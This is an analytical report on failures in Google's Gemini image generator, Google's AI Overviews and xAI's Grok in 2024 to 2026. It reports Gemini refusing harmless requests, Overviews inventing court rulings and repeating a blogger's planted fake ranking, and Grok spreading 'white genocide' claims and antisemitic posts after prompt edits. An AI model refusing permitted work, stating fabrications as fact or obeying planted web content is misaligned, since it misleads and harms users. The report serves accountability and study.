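In February 2024 Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini and gave it an image generator built on the Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks users were sharing its pictures of a female pope, Black Vikings and racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Critics picked the worst examples. When a reporter for The Verge asked for "an American woman", the results included two white-looking women, according to a copy of the article on downes.ca. So Gemini could draw white people, although it refused some requests for them.

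The false pictures came from short, plain requests. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) shows that Gemini produced them even when asked for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king". The article argues that Gemini was probably rewriting users' requests.

Image generators often do this for reasons that have nothing to do with race. A short request leaves most of a picture undecided, so a language model fills in the details first. In Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, published by the Brookings Institution, tests of OpenAI's generator DALL-E 3 show the process:

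1. The user types a short request, such as "generate a banana".
2. A language model expands it into a paragraph that specifies a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background.
3. If the request concerns people, the language model may also add words about who they are. "A group of rich people" became "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people" in front of a mansion.
4. The image model draws what the longer text describes.

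Step 3 exists because image models reproduce the stereotypes in their training pictures. When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E for "a successful person" 20 times, the expanded descriptions did not mention race, sex or age, yet every picture appeared to show a young white man. OpenAI had started adding terms such as "Black" or "female" to requests in July 2022, after similar complaints about an earlier version.

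The added instructions work unevenly. Of 20 pictures of "a group of rich people", slightly fewer than half showed some diversity. When Baum and Villasenor dropped "a group of" from the prompt, the instruction was no longer added. The topic blocks in Microsoft's Zo were similarly sensitive to wording, since the word "Muslim" triggered them whatever the user meant.

### Whether Gemini rewrote requests

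*Google's Culture of Fear*, Solana's article on the website Pirate Wires, gives the most detailed account of Gemini's own system. According to the unnamed employees Solana interviewed, Gemini passed each image request to a smaller language model that rewrote it for diversity. Engineers had trained this model on examples written by a third model, which followed several pages of instructions. The smaller model could turn a request for an auto mechanic into several descriptions, such as one of an Asian mechanic and one of an African American woman. The image model then checked these descriptions against other safety rules, generated the images and checked them again.

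Pirate Wires is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies and relies on anonymous sources, so the details of its account call for caution. The general mechanism is better supported. A user on X reportedly got Gemini to describe a similar process, and Ars Technica found that description consistent with how such systems work. But the Australian Academy of the Humanities cautioned that the use of rewriting had been inferred from the pictures.

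In an article carried by Anchorage Daily News (2024), Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, said Google might have been adding ethnic terms to requests or giving priority to darker skin when choosing which finished pictures to display. The second method would leave the user's text unchanged. Google declined to answer the reporters' questions.

### Why a rule without exceptions fails

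Adding variety makes sense when a request doesn't specify a person's appearance. The table uses examples from Google, Ars Technica, and Baum and Villasenor to show what happens when a system adds a randomly chosen ethnic description to every request.

| Request | What already settles the people's appearance | Effect of the added description |
|---|---|---|
| A person walking a dog | Nothing | A plausible picture |
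| A white veterinarian with a dog | The user's own words | It can contradict the request |
| A medieval British king | History | A false picture in most cases |
| A street scene in Tokyo | The local population | An unlikely mix of people |

Requests like the one for a king are the hardest to handle with a simple rule, because they don't mention race and recognizing that they should be left alone takes some knowledge of medieval Britain. The image model doesn't catch the error, because it is designed to draw what the text describes, however unlikely. Ars Technica suggested that Google could tell the system not to add diversity to historical subjects.

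A fault like this should appear almost immediately in testing. Suppose the rule randomly picks one of five ethnic descriptions for each picture, only one description suits a medieval British king, and each request produces four pictures. All four would be plausible in only one request out of 625. Google's testers would have needed only one request for a picture of a king, a pope or a Viking to find the fault, whereas Microsoft could say that Bing's strangest replies came from unusually long conversations.

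### Raghavan's two faults

Google paused the generation of images of people on February 22. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president who had also presented Bard in Paris, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases where it clearly should not. The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

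The first fault explains the Vikings, and the second explains why some users who asked for white people got a refusal. Raghavan did not explain what had made the model more cautious "over time", and the phrase is puzzling because the feature was only three weeks old. He also did not mention prompt rewriting, and "tuning" could mean retraining the model, changing its instructions or both.

His account also leaves out why nobody stopped the launch. *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that Google's co-founder blamed the failure mostly on "not thorough testing". SiliconANGLE (2024) relays a Bloomberg report that the feature had passed several internal reviews, although Google had not tested all the ways it might produce unexpected results. Solana's sources claimed that the team had heard warnings about "overdiversification" before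 the launch. If that is true, Google knew of the risk but had no check that would stop the launch. Those sources are anonymous, however, whereas Brin admitted the poor testing despite having an interest in defending the company.

According to Raghavan, the tuning was meant to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and pictures of real people. The reviews may have covered the same risks. A reviewer who checked only for those would have passed a picture of an Asian Viking.

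Gemini's text answers also caused trouble. *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (Albergotti, 2024) describes answers that equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's. Rewriting image requests cannot explain these answers, and Raghavan's post covers only images.

### Google Photos and the theory of overcorrection

An older Google failure looks like the reverse of this one. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by subject, had labeled photos of him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologized and stopped the app from using the label at all. When journalists tested the app in 2018 and 2023, it still could not find pictures of gorillas.

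Gemini's pictures are hard to explain as an overcorrection for that error. Raghavan did not mention Google Photos, and Photos assigned labels to existing pictures while Gemini created new ones, so making Gemini's pictures more diverse would not have corrected the fault in Photos. Google still had good reason to fear another product that insulted Black people, and the memory of the Photos error may have influenced some of the people involved.

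The stereotypes in other image generators are a much closer precedent because they were recent, involved the same kind of product, and are directly addressed by adding diversity. Similar errors also appeared in products from companies without Google's history. Baum and Villasenor note that Meta's Imagine AI drew racially diverse Founding Fathers, and Ars Technica had noticed what looked like the same hidden additions to prompts in Imagine in December 2023. Gemini therefore clearly overcorrected for an industry-wide problem, but tracing that overcorrection back to Photos is speculative.

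This also weakens Solana's view that Google's internal politics explain the failure. Those politics may have made employees less willing to object, but the technique was already common. Albergotti's explanation was that Google tried to reduce bias and failed, after competition had forced it to move faster. His account fits the comparison with Meta better, but Google is still responsible for repeating a problem that OpenAI had publicly begun working on 19 months earlier.

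### Pichai's memo and the return of people

Pichai wrote to employees on February 27 that some of Gemini's text and image responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes, and more evaluation and red teaming. Albergotti published the full memo, which Google confirmed. In it, Pichai did not say which check had been missing or who would be able to stop a launch.

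Pichai gave some detail in April in *Building for our AI future*, telling employees that Google was standardizing launch requirements for AI features and investing more in red teaming. He moved the Responsible AI teams in Google's research division to Google DeepMind, which builds the models, and said that other responsibility teams had recently joined the central Trust and Safety group. Common launch requirements could have prevented the image failure if they had covered accuracy. But he also presented the reorganization as a way to improve "velocity and execution", and Google launched AI Overviews, its AI-written answers to searches, the following month.

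Google waited six months before restoring Gemini's ability to generate images of people. It had promised an improved version "soon" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), and Michigan Public (2024) reported that a relaunch was expected within weeks. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the announcement of the feature's return to August 28.

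Google's *New in Gemini* announced a limited return of generating images of people, with early access for paying subscribers and business customers, starting in English, through a new model called Imagen 3. The feature excluded photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, pictures of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google wrote that it had improved its evaluation sets, carried out red teaming and adopted clear product principles, but gave no test results. The six-month delay in a competitive market is some evidence that the new checks could hold back a release, though Google may just have been waiting for Imagen 3 to be ready.

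### Image releases in 2025 and 2026

It is much harder to tell whether those checks applied to later image models. In August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, nicknamed Nano Banana. That November, Willison stressed how different it was from older image models such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, and how closely it could follow detailed instructions. Exceptions written for the old system may not work in such a model, but engineers can reuse the evaluation sets, since they can give any image generator the same prompts about kings and popes.

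Outsiders cannot see Google's internal reviews. To judge whether this happened, they would need published results for historical requests, open-ended requests and refusals. Without those results, the August 2024 return is still the clearest public sign of the process Pichai promised, and there is too little evidence to say whether Google followed it for its 2025 and 2026 image models. A lack of scandal would not show that it did, because a newer model might avoid the old mistakes even if nobody had tested for them.

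## Google: errors in AI answers to searches since 2024

Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, three months after it paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. An AI Overview is a short answer, written by a language model, that Google places above the ordinary search results. Within about two weeks, users were sharing answers that recommended using glue to keep cheese on pizza and suggested eating rocks. Unlike a chatbot such as Bard, which people have to open, an Overview appears automatically and users cannot switch it off, so its errors also reach people who never chose to ask an AI.

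### How Google makes an AI Overview

Google outlined the process in a post at the end of that month. It has roughly four steps:

1. A user types a query, and Google's software decides whether to show an Overview.
2. The search system retrieves relevant pages from Google's index of the web.
3. A version of the Gemini language model writes a summary based on those pages.
4. Google displays the summary with links to supporting pages.

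Whether Google shows an AI Overview depends heavily on how the query is worded. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending queries into Google over 40 days in spring 2026. Overviews appeared for 65% of the queries that began with a question word such as "how", but for fewer than 10% of the others.

Google defended the design mainly by arguing that Overviews show only information that "top web results" support, so they generally don't invent facts as other language model products might. Google wrote that when an Overview is wrong, the system has usually misread the query, misread the language of a page, or found little good information. This explains the errors of May 2024 fairly well, but it assumes that the model keeps to the pages it retrieves, and later tests cast doubt on that.

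### Glue, rocks and missing serious pages

The advice about glue appears to have come from a Reddit thread and the advice about rocks from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, according to The Verge's report on Google AI Overviews. Both were written as jokes, but the Overviews presented them as real advice.

Google attributed its answer about eating rocks to a "data void", a topic on which the web has little good material. Almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, so hardly any serious answers existed. The satirical article did address the question, and a geological software company had republished it on its website. Google's software may have rated that copy as more trustworthy than the original.

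Data voids cause fewer problems on an ordinary results page, because readers can see that a link leads to The Onion and recognize the claim as a joke. An Overview presents the same claim in neutral prose under Google's name. Google noted that the Overview had "faithfully linked" to one of the few sites that tackled the question. By the usual test the answer was therefore grounded, meaning it matched a source, as Gemini's false Gouda figure later did.

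Before the launch, Google red teamed the feature, evaluated it on samples of typical queries and tested it on part of its search traffic. Typical queries rarely fall into a data void, so those samples were unlikely to reveal this fault. Testers could have looked for it by asking absurd questions, although these would have been harder to think of than asking Gemini for an image of a medieval king.

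Google also said many of the circulating screenshots were fake. It said Overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared, and it encouraged people to run such searches themselves. This was a fair warning to anyone counting failures from social media posts. But a later search cannot prove that a screenshot is fake, because Google's system may write a new answer each time and Google was removing bad answers that same week.

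In the post, Google defended the feature with two claims, neither of which gave an error rate. It said Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a web page above the results, but did not say how accurate those were. It also said that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an Overview had led to a content policy violation. That count covers harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited material, so it might not have included answers that were merely wrong.

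### The fixes of May 2024

Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements and described these:

- better detection of nonsensical queries that should not get an Overview, and less use of satire and humor;
- less use of user-generated content, such as forum posts, where it could offer misleading advice;
- restrictions on showing Overviews for queries where they had not proved helpful;
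- further limits on when Overviews appear for health searches, in addition to an existing aim of not showing them for hard news.

Most of these changes affect whether an Overview appears or which kinds of pages it uses. None makes the model better at detecting errors in a particular page.

The most visible effect at first was that Overviews became rarer. The Verge reported data from BrightEdge, a search marketing company, showing that the share of queries with an Overview fell from 11% on June 1 to 7% on June 30, while links to Reddit and Quora dropped sharply. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) puts the share at 13% to 20% in mid-2025 and gives two estimates for July 2026, 43% from the analytics firm Similarweb and 48% from its competitor Semrush. These companies may sample different queries, so their figures do not form a single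 series, but the share has clearly risen. Wider use does not by itself break a promise, because Google had only said it would hold Overviews back where they were unhelpful, and its models improved in the meantime. However, the remaining filters now have to screen many more answers.

### Made-up sayings and events that never happened

In spring 2025, users found that AI Overviews would explain proverbs the users had just made up, and some Overviews got the current year wrong. An invented proverb is an almost pure data void, since there are no pages about it. Google had announced detection of nonsensical queries a year earlier, but it did not reliably stop these explanations, probably because a made-up proverb is grammatical and looks much like a real one.

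Later that year Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The Overview replied that there were no credible reports that Hogan had died, directly above a link to a Daily Mail article about his death. The search system had evidently found a relevant page, but the summary contradicted it. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes the case.

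Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for children, tested the same weakness more systematically in its assessment *Google Search*, and gave Google's AI search features its lowest rating. Between May 19 and July 1, 2026, its researchers ran more than 2,600 tests on accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. Some questions had a false premise, such as one asking for the result of a Senate vote that had not taken place. Overviews rejected the premise only about half the time, while AI Mode, a conversational version of Google Search, did so about 80% of the time.

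Some of the false answers were detailed. When asked about a Supreme Court ruling on student data privacy "last Thursday", the Overview described a unanimous decision and named a defendant, although no such ruling existed. In another test, it listed the final provisions of a children's online safety bill that had not been signed into law. It also invented a Common Sense Media rating of a Snapchat feature.

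The answers are more accurate on dates and current facts. Overviews correctly answered 85% to 90% of questions such as who currently holds an office. Both features were fully accurate about 75% of the time on news from the preceding days. When they made mistakes, they usually got the general story right but a number or name wrong.

Google has made some progress with gibberish. Schwartz (2026) reported on October 12, 2026, in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, that Google often shows Overviews for typos and for queries that match no pages. Some of these Overviews tell users that they seem to have made a typo or typed at random. This departs from Google's 2024 plan to show no Overviews for nonsensical queries, but these answers are true and harmless. Sensible-looking questions about things that do not exist are a harder problem. AI Mode rejects more false premises than Overviews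 do, so Google apparently has a better method that it has not applied to its most visible product.

### The Guardian's investigation of health answers

In January 2026 the Guardian found that some of Google's AI Overviews could put sick people at risk. Google then removed some of them, the newspaper reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026). The best-known error concerned liver blood tests. Overviews listed normal ranges without explaining that these depend on age, sex and ethnicity, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). A person with serious liver disease could compare their result with the list and wrongly conclude that they were healthy. The Guardian also found a critical error about pancreatic cancer, according to *Google removes some AI health summaries after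 investigation finds “dangerous” flaws* (Edwards, 2026).

The answers about liver tests differ from those about glue and rocks, because many serious sources cover the normal ranges for these tests. The summary left out the conditions needed to interpret the numbers, and a filter against satire or forum posts would not help with that.

Google withdrew the Overviews for two exact queries, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Two days after the removal was reported, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed that those searches no longer produced an Overview. But slightly reworded versions could still produce one, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. A Google spokesperson declined to discuss individual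 removals and said the company acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies.

In 2024 Google wrote that it does not simply "fix" queries one by one but works on updates for broad sets of them. Its visible response to the Guardian, a block on two phrases, was close to fixing queries one by one, though Google may have made broader changes without announcing them. Blocking a dangerous answer at once is sensible, but as a lasting fix it has the same limit as a filter on a single slur, because patients will phrase their questions in other ways.

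### Health answers after the withdrawals

Eight months later, Agnoli, Barna and two colleagues at Northwestern University tested how Overviews handled health questions in general (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). They submitted 3,611 questions to Google between September 16 and 18, 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians wrote out what a good answer to each question should contain and which errors it should avoid. Google showed an Overview for 96.4% of the questions, so its limits on health searches rarely stopped one from appearing.

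The Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, which is consistent with the liver answers. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews made at least one such claim. However, 93.4% of the Overviews graded on a general check for factual errors passed, and on questions about emergencies, 94.9% directed the reader to care with suitable urgency.

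These scores probably make Overviews look somewhat worse than they are in everyday use. HealthBench questions are longer than typical searches, and its scoring was designed for chatbot answers, which can be longer than an Overview. A length limit can explain missing information but not a harmful claim, so the low completeness score is weaker evidence against Google than the 22.2%. A language model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers, although in a sample it agreed with physicians slightly more closely than the physicians agreed with one another.

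Before the Guardian's investigation, Google's limits also failed to keep Overviews off searches about baby care and pregnancy, a sensitive part of health care. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Hu and colleagues found Overviews on 84% of these searches, often without medical warnings.

Common Sense Media focused on mental health. Its researchers identified 214 prompts that disclosed dangerous behavior, explicit symptoms or an acute crisis. Overviews supplied a hotline or medical referral for 58% of them, compared with 77% for AI Mode. When a tester wrote about feeling better after vomiting, the Overview called this completely normal and explained the biology. Some answers recommended an eating disorder helpline that had been disconnected since 2023. Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety and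 chose prompts meant to reveal failures, so its percentages do not describe ordinary searches. Recommending a disconnected helpline is still a clear mistake, and Google could prevent it by checking a short list of telephone numbers. Google told the organization that it had made changes to address some of the report's prompts, so it was again responding to known wordings.

### The Oumi test

In April 2026, The New York Times published the most widely quoted measurement of Overviews' accuracy. At the newspaper's request, Oumi, an AI startup, ran 4,326 searches using questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark. People wrote the questions so that each had one indisputable answer that would not change over time. Oumi ran the searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and repeated them in February 2026, after Google upgraded to Gemini 3.

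The accuracy of Google's AI answers rose from 85% to 91% with its newer system. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. These figures mean that the share of all searches with an answer that was both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

The errors arose at different steps. When asked about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's place in the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google retrieved the organization's own page, which listed him, but its summary incorrectly reported no record of his induction. For the year when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the Overview gave 1987 instead of 1986. It linked to three poor sources, which were a Facebook post without the date, an imprecise travel blog and a Wikipedia page that gave both years, and the model resolved the conflict incorrectly.

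Google said the study had "serious holes". In the fuller statement quoted in Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Google objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, and that the old benchmark was full of errors and its questions did not reflect what people search for.

All three objections have some merit. A mistake in the answer key usually makes a correct answer count as wrong, so the true accuracy on these questions may be above 91%. The questions are also unusually hard, since OpenAI kept only those that at least one of its older models had failed, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out. But the benchmark was meant for models without internet access, so its questions should be easier for a search engine. The Decoder adds that the test did not compare Overviews with ordinary search results, so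 it cannot show whether people ended up better or worse informed. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the point about unrepresentative questions was "somewhat valid", but insisted that outside evaluations are essential to avoid conflicts of interest.

The objection to AI grading matters most for the figure on linked pages. Oumi checked answers with its own model, HallOumi. When Agnoli and colleagues compared HallOumi with human coders on 100 statements, the coders found 67% supported and HallOumi found 54%. Because HallOumi was stricter than the coders, the 56% is probably too high. But strictness alone does not easily explain the rise from 37%, unless the newer answers differed in a way that triggered more false alarms.

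Xu and colleagues split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11% of them. Social media pages that the researchers did not collect might have supported about half of that 11%. Because an average Overview contained about 13 claims, 58% of the Overviews had at least one unsupported claim. This is very close to Oumi's 56%, although the two studies used different searches and did not measure exactly the same thing.

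### How many wrong answers an hour

The New York Times used Oumi's result and Google's search volume to estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, and Oumi's 9% error rate would make about 51 million of those answers wrong. Sims assumes in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* that one answer in ten is wrong, which gives more than 57 million an hour.

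Both calculations assume that every search shows an Overview. Correcting them requires the share of ordinary searches that do, but estimates of that share vary widely with the queries chosen. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found Overviews for 97% of its 499 English test queries, and Agnoli and colleagues found nearly the same share for health questions. Such test sets are a poor guide to ordinary searches because people often type only one or two words. In the data from Xu and colleagues, Google showed an Overview for 58% of queries with six or more words but only 3.4% of those with two.

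The most representative evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, where Chapekis and colleagues recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. Most of the expansion of AI Overviews came later, so the table also includes the July 2026 estimates from Similarweb and Semrush.

| Share of searches with an Overview | Basis | Overviews per hour | Wrong answers per hour at a 9% error rate |
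|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Chapekis and colleagues, March 2025 | 103 million | 9 million |
| 43% | Similarweb, July 2026 | 245 million | 22 million |
| 48% | Semrush, July 2026 | 274 million | 25 million |
| 100% | Assumption in the press figures | 571 million | 51 million |

The Similarweb share is a reasonable choice for mid-2026. It gives about 22 million wrong answers an hour, less than half the uncorrected figure. The number was probably between 9 and 22 million an hour when Oumi ran its second test in February.

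The error rate is the less reliable part of the calculation because the 9% comes from difficult trivia. Many people ask Google easier questions, and others ask long medical questions, on which its AI does worse. If the real rate were 3%, the estimate for mid-2026 would fall but still be about 7 million errors an hour. Nobody outside Google has the data to be more exact.

Few readers catch these errors by checking the links. In the Pew data, 1% of visits to a page with an Overview led to a click on a cited source. Google tells users in fine print to double-check the responses, but the page's design gives them little reason to do so.

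### Filtering queries and judging sources

The 2024 limit on user-generated content seems to have had some lasting effect. Xu and colleagues found that social media, video sites and forums supplied 14% of the links in Overviews, compared with 50% of the links on the first page of ordinary results, and Reddit accounted for less than 1% of Overview links. User-generated content seems more prominent in other samples. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources in the Oumi test, and Common Sense Media classified 29% of the citations from Overviews and AI Mode as user-generated. The samples used different questions, which probably explains much of the gap.

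The kind of website is only a rough guide to whether a page is right. Such tallies count a hospital's YouTube video as user-generated content, but not an invented claim on someone's personal website. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had made up. A day later, Google repeated the ranking and cited his victory. A Google spokesperson replied that most examples of this kind are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn’t actually do".

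Google had said much the same about the rocks, and it is probably right that such searches are rare. But Germain filled a data void on purpose, whereas the joke in 2024 had ended up in one by accident. Lily Ray, a marketing specialist whose theory he was testing, said people can make themselves appear to be world experts by saying so in a blog post. Someone with a product to sell has a much stronger reason to try this than a journalist does.

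Studies disagree on whether Overviews choose worse sources than ordinary search. Xu and colleagues gave the websites in Overviews an average credibility score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the whole first page. The advantage reversed when they counted only the top three results, which users are most likely to read. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that Overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and less on universities and government services. The pages cited in Overviews scored lower than the top five ordinary results on four of six quality criteria, but the differences were small.

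Better sources might improve AI Overviews less than expected. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the linked pages supported an Overview and how well it met the physicians' standards. Overviews with no links scored about the same as the others. One explanation they consider is that Gemini writes much of the answer from what it learned in training and then attaches pages that fit. Their data cannot confirm this. If it is true, Google's description of Overviews as summaries of top results is incomplete, and removing bad pages from the retrieval step would correct only some of the errors.

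Google's most durable fixes are therefore the ones that recognize a particular kind of query, such as random typing or an exact phrase that a newspaper has reported. A new wording can get past them. Google has not kept its broader 2024 promise that Overviews would stop passing on misleading material. The liver answers and the hot dog ranking both resemble the earlier failure, and the hot dog ranking also has the same cause, a page that the system took at face value. In June, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reported a ruling that gives Google a stronger incentive to solve this. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology told Ortiz that the company had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data of its own. Until it does, outsiders will have to keep judging its fixes by sending Google thousands of questions and grading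 the answers themselves.

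## xAI: changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

Three times in 2025, xAI traced a public failure of its chatbot Grok to a few lines in the bot's instructions, which staff can change faster than almost any other part of the system. The source of Grok's failures was usually clearer than that of Google's search errors, which came from several parts of the system at once and often left outsiders unable to tell which part had failed.

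People on X, Musk's social network, can ask Grok a question by tagging it in a post. Grok often replies in a public post of under 450 characters, as Czopek (2025) explains in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Anyone can therefore see a bad answer as soon as Grok posts it.

### February: an instruction to ignore critical sources

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and Musk promoted it as a "maximally truth-seeking AI". Some of its early answers were hostile to him. In one, the bot replied that he and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty, which xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin called a "really terrible and bad failure". A few days later a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots, covered by VentureBeat, of an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

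*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports Babuschkin's explanation that an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk had not been involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. He thought "the system is working as it should" because users could read the prompt and catch the problem.

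The correction was quick, but one employee had been able to change Grok's answers for everyone, and the only review came from people outside xAI after the change was live. The prompt was also less open than Babuschkin suggested. The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump* (2025) points out that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was only meant to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident.

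Removing the line did not fully restore the old answers. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), tests in April showed that Grok no longer described Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The article suggests that xAI may have retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way. Grok also searches the web and X, so its answers can shift when the available posts change. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for more openness about controls other than the prompt.

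### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

The second change went live at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14. For several hours that day, Grok answered posts about many subjects with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that there is an organized campaign to kill the country's white farmers. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* recounts that when one user asked about the baseball player Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok gave a figure and then discussed farm attacks and an anti-apartheid song. When users complained that its replies were off topic, Grok apologized but often returned to South Africa in the same reply.

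The following day Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. This may have been a side effect of the same edit, because the altered prompt reportedly told the bot to be skeptical of mainstream narratives. But that wording came from Grok, which gave it to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* rightly warns against trusting a chatbot's account of its own instructions.

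xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on May 15 it announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It made three promises, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists:

1. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.
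2. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without a review.
3. It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

By the definition used for Microsoft and Google, the May incident repeated both the technical cause and the missed check of the February incident. Babuschkin said the employee in February had made the change without asking anyone. In May there was a review process, but xAI said someone had circumvented it. If staff can put a change live without review, the process works only when they choose to follow it.

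A test of ten ordinary questions would also have caught the May edit in all but one of 1,024 tries, if the edit sent half of all replies off topic. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that if a new prompt was the cause, xAI had released it "without sufficient testing".

### Why a short instruction affects unrelated answers

The system prompt goes in front of every question, including unrelated ones. If someone adds a 60-word passage about South Africa and a user then asks a 15-word question about baseball, four fifths of those 75 words concern South Africa. The rest of the prompt lowers that share somewhat, but post-training has also taught the model to treat the company's instructions as important. Unless the passage specifies when it applies, little stops the model from including it in an answer about baseball. Gemini's picture rule failed similarly, by adding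 diversity to requests that should have been exceptions.

Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, inferred the cause from this effect before xAI confirmed it. He told 404 Media that a more careful change to the model itself would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer. Riedl mentioned other possibilities, including a bad round of fine-tuning, but xAI's statement supported Guzdial's guess.

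The February line did less visible damage because it concerned sources on only one subject, so it made no difference to someone asking about baseball. Instructions about tone, by contrast, can influence every reply. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how these systems respond.

The words in an instruction also carry associations. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their prompts and are still predicting the next word (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Online, people who announce that they are about to be politically incorrect often go on to insult some group. A prompt that uses the phrase "politically incorrect" probably makes such insults more likely, even if its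 author only wanted frankness.

### July: the return of old instructions

By June, Musk was openly unhappy with Grok's politics. He accused it of "parroting legacy media" when it answered that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, which NPR notes is true. On June 21, he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. Czopek found that the replies included false claims about vaccines and secondhand smoke.

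On July 4 Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. That weekend xAI added two instructions to Grok's published prompt. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and it was not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated".

On July 8 Grok repeatedly posted antisemitic messages. It treated a Jewish surname as a sign of hatred toward white people, recommended Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with such hatred, and called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein. Neo-Nazi accounts provoked some of the replies, but others were unprovoked. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction that day, and by the afternoon Grok had apparently stopped posting text. Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

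xAI published its post-mortem late on Friday, July 11. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it. The company gave this sequence:

1. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, an update went live in code upstream of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model writes its reply.
2. The update unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions, old text that the company had meant to stop using.
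3. These instructions changed how Grok interpreted users' posts, and it began to echo extremist views in them.
4. After 16 hours, xAI disabled the bot on X.

xAI looked for the lines responsible by running ablations, which are experiments that remove part of a system to see what changes. Engineers can give the bot the same hostile posts first with all its instructions and then with one line removed. If the hateful replies stop, that line contributed to them. Lines can also work in combination, which makes the search harder. With ten lines, there are ten ways to remove just one, but 1,023 ways to remove one or more.

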